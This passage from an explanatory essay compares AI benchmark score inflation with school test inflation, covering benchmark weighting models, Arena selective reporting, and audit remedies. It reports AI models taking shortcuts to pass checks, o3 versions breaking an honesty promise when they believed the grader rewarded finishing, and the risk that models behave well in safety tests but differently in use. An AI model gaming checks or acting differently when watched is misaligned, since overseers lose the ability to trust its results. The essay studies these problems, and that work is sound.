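Such behaviour varies widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety organization, used 25 scenarios to test how often models took shortcuts to pass a check without doing the work. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each 4.1 per cent. Models from several other developers had rates above 10 per cent. Low rates on a known set of scenarios are encouraging, but developers can train models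 to do well on this test, as they can on any other.

### An AI laboratory in the teacher's place

The economic model that explains why teachers neglect untested material also applies to AI laboratories. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) use it in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* to work out how much each benchmark question should count towards the total score. Most benchmarks weight every question equally.

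In their model, a benchmark designer announces a weight for each question, and a laboratory then decides how to spend its effort. It can do more pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. It can do more supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests with good answers. Or it can do more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high mark. Each activity costs money and raises performance on some questions more than others, and luck affects the results. The weights that bring society the greatest benefit, after subtracting the laboratory's costs and the burden of risk, are:

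v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Here w is the value to society of better performance on each question, and v* is the weight each question should have in the score. The earlier model of reallocation used these letters the other way round, with w for the test weight and v for the importance of the skill. M describes how much performance improves in response to the weights, including how far work on one question helps with others. Σ describes how much results vary by luck, and r is how strongly the laboratory dislikes risk.

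With a single question, the formula becomes:

v* = xw ÷ (x + rs)

where x is how easily performance improves and s is the amount of luck. Suppose that w and r are both 1. A question that is easy to improve and reliable, with x = 4 and s = 1, should have a weight of 0.8. An equally valuable question that is hard to improve and unreliable, with x = 1 and s = 4, should have a weight of only 0.2, because a high weight would expose the laboratory to a lot of risk for little progress. If luck played no part, each question's weight would equal its value.

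When there are several questions, a question that nobody values for itself can deserve a high weight. Suppose society cares only about question B, which is unreliable (s = 2), and question A is much more reliable (s = 0.1). Both have x = 1, r is 1, and the same training helps both, so the off-diagonal entries of M are 0.8. The formula then gives A a weight of 0.60 and B a weight of 0.17. Performance on B improves by 0.65, compared with 0.33 if the designer rewards B alone. A benchmark can therefore be useful even if its questions look nothing like real work, as long as the training that raises its scores also improves the work.

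However, the model leaves out the main causes of score inflation. It assumes that everything society values appears somewhere in the benchmark and that every improvement on a question is real. A designer can use it to decide how to weight the existing questions, but not to estimate how much the benchmark omits or how much of a gain comes from coaching.

Haupt and colleagues also examined questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and other common benchmarks. They estimated each question's value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. Few benchmark questions matched work where the workers clearly welcomed AI. One comparison included 317 questions, of which 52 were mathematical. For each mathematical question, at least one general-knowledge question did better on the workers' preferences.

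Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35 per cent, and pretraining on 14 per cent. A fixed improvement cost about $8,500 on the median question in the fine-tuning group, compared with $250,000 in the pretraining group. Weighting all questions equally would therefore give a laboratory good reason to concentrate on fine-tuning. Results on HellaSwag also depended much more on luck than results on MMLU did, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty.

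These estimates come from models far smaller than the leading ones. The researchers measured costs on models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and luck on models with 410 million, and they cannot tell in which direction the models' small size biases the results. The low value of mathematics also depends on asking only workers. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits scientific users and long-term innovation, two of the main reasons to want an AI that is good at mathematics.

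### Differences that may make inflation worse

In a school, a teacher has to notice a pattern in past tests, plan lessons around it and get pupils to practise. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, Issues in Science and Technology) argues that no person needs to do any of this for an AI model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever earns a high mark, including tricks that no developer has noticed. Automatic training can also search relentlessly for ways to raise a score, including many obvious ones that people miss or ignore.

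An ordinary benchmark run leaves a model unchanged. The model learns from the benchmark only if the developer trains it on the questions, the results or similar tasks. Gasser and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is happening. Developers can choose whether to train on this material, although they can also do so by accident. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had unintentionally included several benchmarks in GPT-4's training data.

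Training can also teach a model to do whatever pleases its grader. This is hard to detect, because whenever the grading is sound, seeking a good grade and trying to do the task properly lead to the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped.

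The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, though by varying amounts. These versions had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 behaved. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training tasks would solve the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will do well on all of them.

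For benchmarks, the danger is greatest when the grading is imperfect or the benchmark measures honesty or caution. A model that optimizes only for its score still has to solve an equation if the grader checks the answer properly, but it may behave well in a safety test and differently in use. An audit test might not reveal this, because the model may optimize for that score too. Education researchers worry that pupils will not try on a test that does not count, whereas such a model may behave best whenever its situation resembles a test. An audit would therefore have to look like ordinary use.

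Developers also have more control than schools over which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been identical, luck would have made the best score too high. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will average about 20 points above the model's true level.

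Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so luck could explain the entire first gap. A company can benefit from that luck by submitting repeatedly and reporting its best score, much as a school could if it were allowed to enter the same pupil 27 times and report the best result.

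Published scores can also be hard to compare because developers test models in different ways. In September 2026, Meta's published results made its Muse Spark 1.3 look better than GPT-6 at coding tasks that require an AI agent. Marie (2026) objects in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies often publish such scores with very little information about the tools, prompts and methods they used.

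NAEP tests every American state under the same rules. Independent groups such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test many AI models, but no body has the authority to test every important one. Independent tests also lack NAEP's protection from pressure, because publishing a score for each named model gives developers a reason to train for the test.

### Differences that may reduce inflation

AI researchers replace benchmarks much faster than schools replace tests. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. Washington, D.C., was still using a 17-year-old edition of its school test in 1986. Fast replacement gives developers less time to adapt to each benchmark, but they may also need less time, as the rapid rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro suggests. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have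 a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful new benchmarks.

Customers provide a check on inflated scores that schools largely lack. A company can give two models the same week's work and keep the better one, whatever their benchmark scores, while parents cannot easily try two schools at once. A developer with inflated scores and a disappointing product should therefore lose business. This check works best where customers can recognize good work. They can see whether a program runs, but may not notice a subtle error in legal advice. Ganhotra says that companies buy tools on the strength of leaderboards, which suggests that many do not rely on their own tests alone. On the Arena, developers can benefit from selective reporting even though ordinary users judge the models.

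Training may also spread its benefits more widely than test preparation does. A teacher with a full timetable can only add an hour to one topic by taking it from another, but a developer can buy more computing power and train on many kinds of task at once. Scores are not inflated if untested skills improve as much as tested ones. In the re-tests described earlier, leading models lost little or nothing on new arithmetic problems, and the best agents solved nearly all the unpublished physics problems. A course textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab cites research in which models' estimated ability rose steadily with the computing power used in training, and the estimated properties of questions carried over between benchmarks. Both findings suggest that benchmarks overlap considerably in what they measure.

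Training can produce narrow gains. In the Arena experiment, a model improved greatly on one kind of question but not on MMLU. However, the experiment used a small model and shifted its fixed training budget towards one source of data. Leading developers train much larger models on far more varied material, which should make such narrow gains less common.

The best evidence of real progress comes from achievements that no benchmark contained. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Nobody could have coached Claude on the proof, because none was known. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean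 and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Schools have few comparable results. The closest are the later degrees and earnings of Texas students, which researchers had to wait years to measure and which depend on much besides learning. A proof of a famous conjecture demonstrates ability much more directly. It is strong evidence that high scores in mathematics reflect more than preparation for tests, although a mathematician guided the work and the proof does not show that every mathematics benchmark is accurate.

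### Work that nobody can mark automatically

A computer can check the results of many tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning, just as it can check a mathematical proof. Progress on these tasks may not extend equally to work without a clear right answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily verified results, but see "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks.

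Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is a study they carried out with others, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing power and $3,000 to spend on using the model. Because the findings were not yet public, the agents could not have learned them in training. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

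The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed ideas much like the original authors', then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second model had similar problems when the researchers repeated the experiment on one of the papers.

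The sample of two papers is small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed. It also tested agents at only one point in time, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than that the gap is growing.

If the gap is real, benchmarks of tasks that a computer can mark will overstate a model's progress across a whole job, even without coaching or cheating.

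### Which remedies could transfer

Audit questions should be easier to use with AI models than with pupils. A school that wants to audit a test needs results from before teachers adapted to it, and it cannot give new questions to pupils from those earlier years. AI researchers can run an old model on new questions if its developer still makes it available. If a model that predates the benchmark does equally well on routine and audit questions, a newer model's lower score on the audit questions is probably not due to those questions being harder. Models also do not get tired or lose lesson time, so researchers can ask them far more questions than a pupil could answer.

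Keeping test questions secret is harder. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system that would borrow several practices from exams such as the SAT, an American college entrance test. Models would answer secret questions in a sealed computer environment. In each round, the organizers would replace some questions and could publish the old ones for others to inspect. Reports would give percentile ranks and separate scores for areas such as mathematics and coding.

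A sealed environment requires developers to hand over their models, which many guard closely. If a model instead runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record the questions. Singh and colleagues point out that companies already collect Arena users' questions this way. Replacing the questions every round also means that scores from different rounds are comparable only if something links them, a problem school test-makers face too. According to the Stanford textbook, item response theory, the statistical method those test-makers use, fits benchmark data well, and in one study 50 carefully chosen questions worked as well as thousands. An auditor could therefore expose fewer secret questions in each test, though it would have to replace them often.

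Rules about reporting would be cheaper. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score, with no withdrawals, and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Ganhotra would require each leaderboard to publish the results of its audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. These rules would work roughly like checking schools' enrolment against their test results. Developers could still run any number of private tests on their own copies of a public benchmark.

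Someone independent would have to enforce all this. Gasser and colleagues recommend regular outside reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and benchmarks that expire unless someone shows they still work. Developers have little more reason than school officials to pay for an audit of their own scores, but they have more reason to audit each other's. Everyone in a school system gains when scores rise, while an AI company loses customers to a rival with inflated scores. Several of the researchers who exposed the Arena's private testing worked for Cohere, a company whose models competed there. But rivals have their own interests, so their audits are most convincing when others can check the data.

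A public body or a group of universities could run something closer to NAEP, with funding that does not depend on developers. Governments could require developers to provide access, which a voluntary group cannot do. To keep the pressure low, the auditor could follow NAEP, which does not publish results for individual schools. For each popular benchmark, it could measure how far gains carried over to secret questions and publish only the average across many models. Buyers would learn which benchmarks to distrust, and no developer would gain much by training for the audit. But buyers could not tell from an average which developer's scores were the most inflated, so they would still need to test models on their own work.
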